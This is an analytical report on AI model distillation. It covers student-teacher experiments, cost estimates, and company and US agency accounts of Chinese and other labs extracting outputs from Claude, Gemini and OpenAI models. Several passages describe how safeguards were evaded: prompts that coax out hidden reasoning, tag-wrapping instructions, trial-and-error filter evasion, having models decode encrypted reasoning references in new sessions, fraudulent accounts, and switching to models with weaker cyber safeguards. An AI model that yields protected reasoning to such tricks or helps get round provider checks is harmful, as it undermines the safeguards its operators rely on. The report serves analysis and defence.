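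Base models had also improved. DeepSeek's smallest student has about as many weights as GPT-2, the smallest student in the 2023 study, but it started from a Qwen model that Alibaba had trained on vastly more text, much of it mathematics and code. Imitation could draw out abilities that the 2023 students lacked. Gudibande and colleagues had already argued that better base models would do more for open AI than extra imitation data.

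The tasks also changed. ShareGPT conversations cover whatever people happened to ask, while the 2025 experiments concentrated on problems with checkable answers and tested the students on similar problems. This resembles the narrow imitation that worked in 2023. The later results refute the claim that students copy only style, but they don't show whether a student can match its teacher on everything the teacher does.

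In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba Cloud used distillation to train a model with 4 billion weights. It outperformed several larger models, including some with 32 billion weights, in mathematics, science and programming, which are again the subjects in which distillation has done best.

### How much computing power distillation saves

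A student's score matters less to a rival than the resources needed to reach it without a teacher. Epoch AI estimated how much pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, an ordinary Qwen2.5 model would have needed to match the Qwen students. On GPQA, it would have needed several times the pre-training compute. On MATH, it would have needed "multiple orders of magnitude" more, which means at least 100 times as much. Because the saving differs so much between the two tests, neither figure can be taken as a measure of a model's general ability.

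Epoch AI therefore looked for models that had kept a wide range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require recalling facts. OpenAI also had full access to the teacher models, so an outsider should expect to do worse.

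Epoch AI guessed from this patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute a rival needs severalfold while preserving broad ability, but probably not tenfold. A three- to fivefold saving would let a follower catch up about six to eight months sooner if the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year, and twelve to eighteen months sooner if it falls threefold. These gains are a large share of the delays that the simple model of falling costs predicts. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be behind, and Epoch AI would be surprised to see a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher keep the same breadth.

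### Exact traces against summaries

Most providers show customers a summary instead of the hidden reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, includes an experiment on how much difference this makes to distillation. OpenAI had a teacher at the level of its GPT-6 Astra model carry out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained one copy of a student model on the summaries and another on the exact traces. Both copies then went through a light round of reinforcement learning.

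OpenAI tested the students on two security tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, the second of which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as web browsers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported the scores below in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). They are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens.

| Test and stage | Summaries | Exact traces | Margin |
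|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

The student trained on exact traces scored meaningfully higher in every comparison in the table. But reinforcement learning raised the other student's SEC-bench Pro score by 29 points, far more than exact traces added at either stage. A rival who gets only summaries can evidently still build a fairly capable model.

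With a small token budget, the order could reverse. At about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the student trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. One possible explanation is that a model trained on long traces also reasons at length and uses up its budget before finishing. Because both students learned from the same teacher, the experiment measures the extra value of exact traces, not how a student with no teacher would have done. OpenAI has an interest in the result because it hides its traces. It plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods.

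OpenAI concluded that training a model on enough traces of permitted work teaches it skills beyond that work. If so, harmless outputs from a safeguarded model can make another model more capable of harm.

### When students also practise on their own

Until recently, academic experiments mostly stopped after fine-tuning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a serious rival would keep training. They trained a range of small open models on the same mathematics questions, using distillation and reinforcement learning separately. Reinforcement learning beat distillation for all but one model. For models with up to 3 billion weights, they also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which beat either method alone.

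They explain the combined result by comparing performance over repeated attempts. Distillation improved a student's first answer less than reinforcement learning did, but it did more to raise the chance of at least one right answer in many tries. Imitating a teacher leads the student to try a wider range of solutions, including some it would rarely have tried otherwise, and reinforcement learning then makes the good ones more common. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce on a problem the student never solves, so even a low success rate is a useful start.

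The ranking of the two methods when each is used alone conflicts with DeepSeek's control, in which distillation won easily. The difference in teachers may explain this, since a weak teacher has less to pass on. Javaheri and colleagues used a teacher with 14 billion weights for most students and one with 1.5 billion for the smallest, while DeepSeek's students learned from R1. Javaheri and colleagues also found that the advantage of full traces over reconstructed ones shrinks after reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's results, that advantage also shrank on SEC-bench Pro, but it grew on ExploitBench.

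Lambert thinks that distillation contributes less to the best open models than it used to, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of their final performance. He writes that fine-tuning sets have contained about a million prompts, and that they begin a long process in which developers generate and filter more data and the model practises. He thinks a closed teacher model is most useful when a developer enters a new field where American laboratories are far ahead, such as the research-level physics problems in the CritPt benchmark. A first set of answers from a frontier model could get the student model started.

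The strongest model may not be the best teacher. Lambert reports that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled to improve their recipes by switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller model that one wouldn't expect often works better. If this is true in general, a company that withheld only its best model might not slow distillation much.

### The missing full-scale comparison

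Nobody has published a clean test of what distillation adds to a frontier model. Remler and Hayum, who regard distillation by Chinese companies as a serious threat, write that an analyst would have to train a Chinese developer's base model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. That requires the base model, the developer's private data and the teacher's outputs, none of which outsiders have. The training could also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

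Comparing finished models can't replace controlled experiments. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, and trail further on abstract puzzles. Remler and Hayum point out that distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a decision to spend limited resources on commercially useful skills. The experiments have limits too, since results from today's small ones may not carry over to harder work. A teacher model that grades a 10,000-token solution may help a student model quite differently from one that grades a 10-million-token project.

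Even small experiments need a control to show whether the student's improvement depended on the particular teacher. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) include one in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, which studies financial reasoning. Their company, CTGT, trained one version of an American open-weight model on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a more advanced model, and another on outputs from the student model itself. Both reached the same score, so at least on that task, the training procedure explained the gain and the stronger teacher added nothing measurable. Without the second version, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the teacher. CTGT sells specialised models of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

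The same study tested whether a student takes on its teacher's refusals. Yu and colleagues asked 76 pairs of questions, each with one question that was politically sensitive in China and a similar one that was not. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher for censorship on the sensitive questions, while the students trained on its outputs stayed at the level of the original American model. The result supports the worry that a student can acquire a teacher's skill without its restrictions, although censorship differs from refusing to help with a weapon.

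### What the outputs cost

The text itself is cheap. One million traces of 10,000 tokens each contain 10 billion tokens, which would cost $150,000 at an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, or $500,000 at $50 per million. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had about 5,000 tokens each. At the lower price, a similar set would cost $60,000, and a thousand traces of 10,000 tokens, enough for an experiment like s1, would cost $150.

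The $150,000 bill is 0.05% of the cost of a $300 million frontier training run, and Remler and Hayum cite an Epoch AI projection that such runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The bill would rise if filtering removed many of the answers. A developer that kept only one in four would pay $600,000 to end up with a million. The provider lists no price for the traces it hides, and working around this takes extra queries and probably disguised accounts.

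Fine-tuning on this much text is also cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass over 10 billion tokens with a student model of 32 billion weights would need about 1,300 hours on a single H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed. This would cost about $4,000 at $3 an hour. A small company could afford all of this, and an amateur could afford the s1 version.

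Most of the expense lies in the student's base model. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, 1,800 times as many as in the million traces, and a rival can use that work for free only because Alibaba published the weights. A developer aiming for the frontier would need a base model much larger than 32 billion weights, and would also have to pay for reinforcement learning and the many experiments that come before a final training run. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

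## What AI companies and US agencies report about extraction campaigns

Experiments can measure what a student model learns from its teacher's text, but outsiders depend mostly on the companies that host the models to learn whether rivals are collecting that text. Since February 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described campaigns to gather their models' outputs in bulk, and three US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of relying on the practice. There is good evidence that somebody collected a great deal of text, but little evidence about how much it helped them.

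### The first disclosures

Google published the first of these reports on February 12. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini, Google's main AI model. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The prompts included an instruction that the language of its "thinking content" had to match the user's language, apparently to make it write out its full reasoning. The questions covered so many subjects that Google thought the sender wanted to copy Gemini's general reasoning ability in languages other than English.

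Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces. It published one sentence of the instructions and named nobody. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers worldwide, whereas later disclosures dealt almost entirely with China. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described the report as a self-assessment that presents Google as both victim and hero.

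Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and attributed to them over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000, but some of its requests are hard to explain as ordinary use. It asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer Claude had already completed and write it out step by step. It had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and the grades would supply the reward for reinforcement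 learning. It also asked Claude to reword politically sensitive questions to get past a censor.

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to a disclosure quoted by Just Security.

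The MiniMax case is the most convincing because Anthropic observed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax sent 13 million requests through false accounts, which few customers do. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, though many customers also switch quickly to a better model.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic published only one prompt, which approximates the real ones. It asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning, as any business customer might. Anthropic's case depends on its having seen variations of this prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Companies also test rivals' models on thousands of questions to compare them with their own, which might account for a small part of such traffic.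 Publishing the logs would settle some of these doubts, but it would also show people trying to evade detection what to avoid.

In a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic also accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of extracting Claude's responses through 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Anthropic called this the "largest known distillation attack" against its models, as quoted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). The exchanges were spread over almost 25,000 accounts and averaged about 26 per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send.

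The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, says the extraction campaigns targeted agentic reasoning (working through a task in many steps), software engineering and long tasks. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* also warns that all of Anthropic's counts are allegations that nobody has independently verified.

### The agencies' advisory and its dates

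On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development rather than a supplement to it.

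For each company, the agencies listed the American models it had used and the skills it was after. Some entries gave more detail. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development and tried to trick the tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. But they gave almost no volumes for individual companies, and no traffic records.

Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called the company-level detail "unusually specific". That detail can be checked against model release dates, and the DeepSeek entry conflicts with them. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed.

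| Model on the agencies' list for DeepSeek | Release | First DeepSeek version it could have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
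| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2, late 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, late 2025 |

The third column allows a few weeks for collecting outputs and training on them, so some rows are judgement calls. For instance, DeepSeek updated R1 six days after Claude Sonnet 4 came out. The other two entries on the list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names OpenAI used. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025, or the first may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024. At most three of the twelve models were therefore available when DeepSeek trained the original R1.

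Later versions of V3 and R1 explain part of the discrepancy. DeepSeek kept the V3 name through V3.2, so every model on the list could have contributed to something called V3. But later versions don't explain the rest of the entry. DeepSeek last updated R1 in May 2025, before Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, and those three models also came out after the period the agencies gave. The most likely explanation is that the agencies combined records from a longer period and put the wrong dates on them.

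The mistake matters most for the agencies' claim about cost. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the training cost at $5.6 million, and the agencies called the figure misleading because it omits "the true cost" of distilled data. But at least nine of the twelve models can't have supplied data for the original V3. Even 10 billion tokens of distilled text would have cost $150,000 at $15 per million, less than 3% of $5.6 million. The figure does understate what V3 cost to develop, mainly because it leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek had said.

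Because its dates are wrong, the entry can't serve as an account of how DeepSeek made the version of R1 released in January 2025. DeepSeek may well have queried all twelve models at some point, and Anthropic's separate evidence about DeepSeek doesn't depend on the advisory.

The dates in most of the other entries are more consistent. The latest model on StepFun's list, GPT-5.2, for example, came out within the stated period of late 2025 to early 2026. MiniMax's list has a smaller discrepancy. Gemini 3 Pro supposedly helped train MiniMax's M2, but Google released it about three weeks after M2 came out. However, MiniMax released an updated M2 in December.

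Moonshot's list has other odd entries. It includes GPT-3, a 2020 model from which developers had little left to learn by 2025, and counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that lets others build on them. Moonshot needed no account, disguised or otherwise, to use that model. It seems the agencies listed the American models they could connect with Moonshot's data, whether or not Moonshot had broken any rules. The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to how much a company extracted from closed models.

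### Getting hidden reasoning out

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, gave much more detail. It described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.AI, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Nearly all these campaigns targeted Claude Opus models, and much of the effort went into recovering reasoning traces that Anthropic hides.

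Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering, and saved the results for fine-tuning. Another laboratory, which Anthropic didn't name, sent over 12,000 requests that each tried a different trick. The great majority failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A filter that stops nearly every trick may therefore protect reasoning traces only until someone finds a trick that works.

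Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature meant to keep Claude's reasoning traces secret. Claude returned a coded reference instead of its raw reasoning, and the API used that reference to look up the trace if the customer continued the conversation. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into readable text.

Three weeks later, OpenAI described nearly the same method in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30. The company said the operators had manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt and transcribe it in another, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

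OpenAI first saw this activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of only four each. By July 28, when it said it had fully stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether the rest was connected. Johnson reports that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and would not say more "for security reasons".

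The two disclosures support each other, since OpenAI and Anthropic both found the same unusual technique in use in mid-2026 and both named Moonshot. But AI companies share information about such campaigns, so OpenAI may have relied partly on what Anthropic had found. The technique alone also can't identify who was responsible, because outside researchers knew of a similar flaw and reported it to OpenAI in August.

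Anthropic also found that Moonshot had been showing Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude. DeepSeek did the same with selected users of coding tools. Both companies also saved exchanges for training, but a company that passes off Claude's answers as its own can sell the capability before distilling it into a model.

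Safeguards on one model led Z.AI to turn to others. Ahead of its GLM 5.3 model, Z.AI built hacking exercises from public databases of software flaws and tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's cyber safeguards disrupted the attempt, and Z.AI gave up on Fable. Its staff then switched to another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the answers, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

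The advisory says Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic mentioned only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos models, and the only one it described was Z.AI's. The agencies may have had other evidence, but they didn't publish it.

### How much text the campaigns collected

An exchange can be a one-line question or a long programming session, so the number of exchanges alone is a poor measure of how much training data they contain. Remler and Hayum cite an estimate by Nathan Lambert, who studies open models at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens each. The table applies this range to the main counts the companies published. The results are rough, particularly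 for the later campaigns, because nobody outside the companies knows how long those exchanges were.

| Disclosure | Company accused | Exchanges or prompts | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | None named | 100,000 | 0.9 to 2.5 billion |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | 13 million | 122 to 325 billion |
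| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 270 to 720 billion |
| Anthropic, September (20 days) | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 3.8 to 10 billion |
| Anthropic, September (17 days) | Z.AI | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| Anthropic, September (14 days) | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 113 to 303 billion |
| Anthropic, September (May to July) | Moonshot | 23 million | 216 to 575 billion |
| Anthropic, September (May to July) | Alibaba | 151 million | 1.4 to 3.8 trillion |
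| OpenAI, September (2 days) | Moonshot, in part | 16,000 | 0.2 to 0.4 billion |

DeepSeek's February total was small. Remler and Hayum cite an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens, more than all the text DeepSeek would have got from Claude. Epoch AI's other figure, about 5,000 tokens for each of 800,000 examples, works out to 4 billion tokens, which is still slightly more. This compares only the amount of text, since most of R1's fine-tuning data probably came from DeepSeek's own models.

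Remler and Hayum wrote that the extracted tokens, even divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the size of that set, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The actual shares were far from equal, with MiniMax's at 19 to 51 times the size of R1's set and DeepSeek's at about a quarter to three-fifths of it.

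A small set of model outputs can still be useful for training. Stanford's s1 model improved sharply at contest mathematics after training on only 1,000 traces, and OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction prompts in two days. When Claude grades an answer, the grade may help the student model more than its length suggests. But it would have been hard to argue from the February numbers that DeepSeek depended on Claude.

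The September numbers are much larger. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, or about 860,000 a day. That daily rate is nearly six times the total Anthropic had reported for DeepSeek five months earlier. Alibaba's implied token total would equal 8% to 21% of the 18 trillion tokens on which it trained its Qwen2.5 models.

Much of this text can't have become training data, though. The totals seem to include customers' requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded to Claude, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and advance its research on model design. Most of the 3 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Z.AI over ten days in June were used to clean up text Z.AI had already extracted. Coding agents also resend the earlier conversation at each step, so a token count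 may include the same passage dozens of times.

How much of the traffic came from each company is also uncertain. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It also didn't explain how the 151 million exchanges relate to the 28.8 million in its June letter, which covered part of the same period. If Alibaba's traffic was steady up to June 5, it must have more than tripled afterwards, to about 2.3 million exchanges a day. This is possible, since Anthropic recorded a peak of nearly 3 million, but Anthropic may also have linked more accounts to Alibaba in the meantime.

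### Whether distillation is the "critical core"

The agencies based this claim on the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. Both are evidence of effort, but showing that distillation was the core of a company's development would require knowing how much worse its models would be without it. A provider can't learn that from its logs, which record who sent which requests and when, but not which answers the company kept after filtering, which model it trained on them, or what it would have used instead.

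Remler and Hayum concede that nobody can yet measure the gain, but argue that these skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. This is a good argument that distillation helps, but it doesn't show that it helps a lot. MiniMax's February extraction would have cost $1.8 million to $4.9 million at the earlier illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, and probably less through shared subscriptions. A company that spends that much presumably expects to gain more, but it might spend it as readily on a useful supplement as on the core of its work.

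Their other evidence is mixed. They quote Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must break free from "their reliance on shortcuts". They also point out that China has a less developed industry for supplying expert-written data and practice environments for reinforcement learning, like those that Scale AI and Mechanize sell to American developers. The second point seems stronger because it identifies something the companies need and might struggle to buy at home. It also fits Anthropic's finding that Z.AI had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. However, Chinese developers could get some of this material from their own models or from open-weight ones.

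Anthropic was more direct about the benefits, saying in February that the rapid progress of these laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In September it reported that its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It said the gains could extend to dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects. These findings agree with OpenAI's experiment on exact traces, but the research concerns what a student model could learn, and Anthropic gave no figures for the gains.

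Lambert is more doubtful. He thinks a closed teacher model helps most in fields new to the developer, which would make distillation a good way to start on a skill but less important afterwards.

SCSP charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up came before or near the start of the period the agencies described, so the chart doesn't support the claim. It doesn't refute the claim either, because undetected campaigns may have begun earlier and American developers may have sped up during 2025. SCSP itself cautions that convergence doesn't establish causation, and it credits Chinese engineers with real advances.

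The US government had sounded less impressed in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities of industrial-scale distillation but said they could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improved, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The two statements are compatible, since a company can build its strategy around distillation and still produce weaker models than the ones it copies. But if both are right, Chinese progress should slow noticeably whenever American companies cut off access.

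The published evidence therefore does not fully support the "critical core" claim. It suggests that several Chinese companies regularly used closed American models in the later stages of training, some on a very large scale by mid-2026. The "critical core" claim is more plausible for Alibaba's recent models than for the original R1, which the agencies' own list fits worst.

### Replies and interests

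China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. It said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry's description of distillation is accurate, and Anthropic and the agencies say much the same. They object to false accounts, evasion of regional limits and broken terms of use, which the general legitimacy of distillation doesn't excuse.

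Public replies from the accused companies are harder to find. CyberScoop, the news site that published Johnson's article, asked Moonshot for comment but printed no response. SCSP notes that Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about the supply of AI chips. Little can be inferred from the companies' silence, because a bill before Congress would direct the government to identify and punish companies that distil American models without permission, and lawyers would probably advise them to say little.

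The accusers also have interests at stake. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheaper Chinese models, and accusations of copying may discourage customers from using those models. Anthropic also supports US export controls on advanced chips. Its February post argued that people who didn't know about the distillation campaigns would wrongly conclude from rapid Chinese progress that the controls had failed. This argument holds only if distillation contributed a lot to that progress, which is the least supported part of the account.

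These interests give more reason to doubt the claims about benefit than to doubt the counts. A company gains little by announcing that thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its checks, and in describing Z.AI's switch, Anthropic in effect admitted that one of its own models had comparatively weak safeguards.

The counts may well be too low. Customers can also reach Claude and other closed models through cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the model's developer. Remler and Hayum point out that each host therefore sees only part of a campaign that uses several hosts. A laboratory can also acquire a closed model's outputs without sending any requests. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

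## Evidence from the accused developers' documents and models

A provider can count the requests that reach its servers, but it can't see what a customer does with the answers. Developers' own papers and tests on their released models provide some of this missing information. The papers show conclusively that developers in China and elsewhere train on closed models' outputs. The tests are harder to interpret, because two models can resemble each other even if neither was trained on the other's outputs.

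### What the Chinese documents describe

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of over 300 Chinese documents, including research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records. AsiaOne reprinted it as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters concluded that distillation had spread in China from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. Researchers described using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Companies then built software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the material for training smaller Chinese models.

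The most detailed example is a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples, which they could reuse on any model without sending OpenAI another request. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this attracted developers short of computing power, since they could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. A provider that closes an account also can't take back what the customer has already saved.

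Alibaba described a more systematic method in April 2025. Its researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, which helped them train a smaller model to organise such work. GPT-4o was by then 21 months old and far from OpenAI's best model, but its output was apparently still useful for training on this task.

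These papers are better evidence of distillation than a provider's logs, because the developers say what they did with the outputs. But they cover only what developers were willing to publish, and none of the three examples describes how a company built its flagship model. They also don't establish that anyone broke the rules, since OpenAI's terms allow exceptions to the restriction on using its outputs to develop competing models.

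Government documents are similarly limited as evidence. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a manufacturing policy that supports distillation, among other ways of adapting models. Reuters found no instruction in it to distil American models, and a factory could follow the policy by distilling a Chinese model.

Reuters reported that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. This agrees with the controlled experiments, in which student models came closest to matching their teachers in the subjects they had trained on.

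Reuters' three anonymous sources disagreed about how much distillation had helped. A US official said Washington believed that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published examples fit the second view better, because in each one the developer added a skill to an existing model. However, a company that depended on distillation for its best model would have little reason to publish a paper about it.

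### Developers outside China

American developers also train on other companies' models, and some document it thoroughly. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built a system that searches papers, code and data descriptions for the models and data sets behind a release. They applied it to four well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI, Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. Between 75% and 82% of the dependencies they verified came from outside the developer's organisation, most commonly from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. Those percentages include benchmarks and ordinary data sets, so they overstate how much of the dependence was distillation.

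A training script for Olmo 3 names data sets built from answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. DR Tulu's main paper credits OpenAI models with generating its training data, but its appendix also lists data from ScholarQA, a research tool that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The main paper doesn't disclose that DR Tulu learned from Claude. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that some of the dependencies they found surprised even the developers. Their method finds only documented dependencies, so the true number is probably higher.

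Elon Musk's company xAI is the best-known American case among closed developers. InternetUA's *xAI Ілона Маска під підозрами у використанні даних Claude від Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had partly used OpenAI's technology to train its Grok models, and called this an industry practice. A court admission by the company's head is strong evidence that xAI did this, though this second-hand account doesn't say how much data xAI used or for which versions of Grok.

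The article also relays a more serious allegation from other media, that xAI spent months using Claude's answers to train its programming models. After Anthropic cut off xAI's API access in January 2026, xAI engineers allegedly continued through personal accounts and intermediary services. If true, this is the same behaviour that Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies, but the article provides no documents or traffic figures to support the allegation.

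### Tests on a finished model

When a developer doesn't admit to training on another model's answers, outsiders can look for evidence of it in the finished model. The simplest test is to ask the model who made it. A model trained on Claude's answers may have seen many in which Claude gives its name, and may repeat them. But a developer can remove such sentences with a text search, and a model could also learn them from the many chatbot conversations on public web pages. On a company's own service, the answer might come from another company's model. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude, so when "Kimi" called itself Claude, the answer could have been correct. Testing downloaded weights avoids the forwarding problem.

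Another approach is to measure how similar two models' texts are. Rawat, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026). They distilled small open models from three known teachers, kept the 19 students that had improved, and tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates. A standard measure of similarity in meaning identified Llama 3.3 70B every time it was the teacher. It identified Qwen3-8B for one student in six and GPT-OSS-120B for none, both worse than guessing.

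Their own method worked much better. It uses an earlier version of the suspected student as a reference and measures how much better the later version has become at predicting each candidate's text:

score = (earlier version's loss) − (later version's loss)

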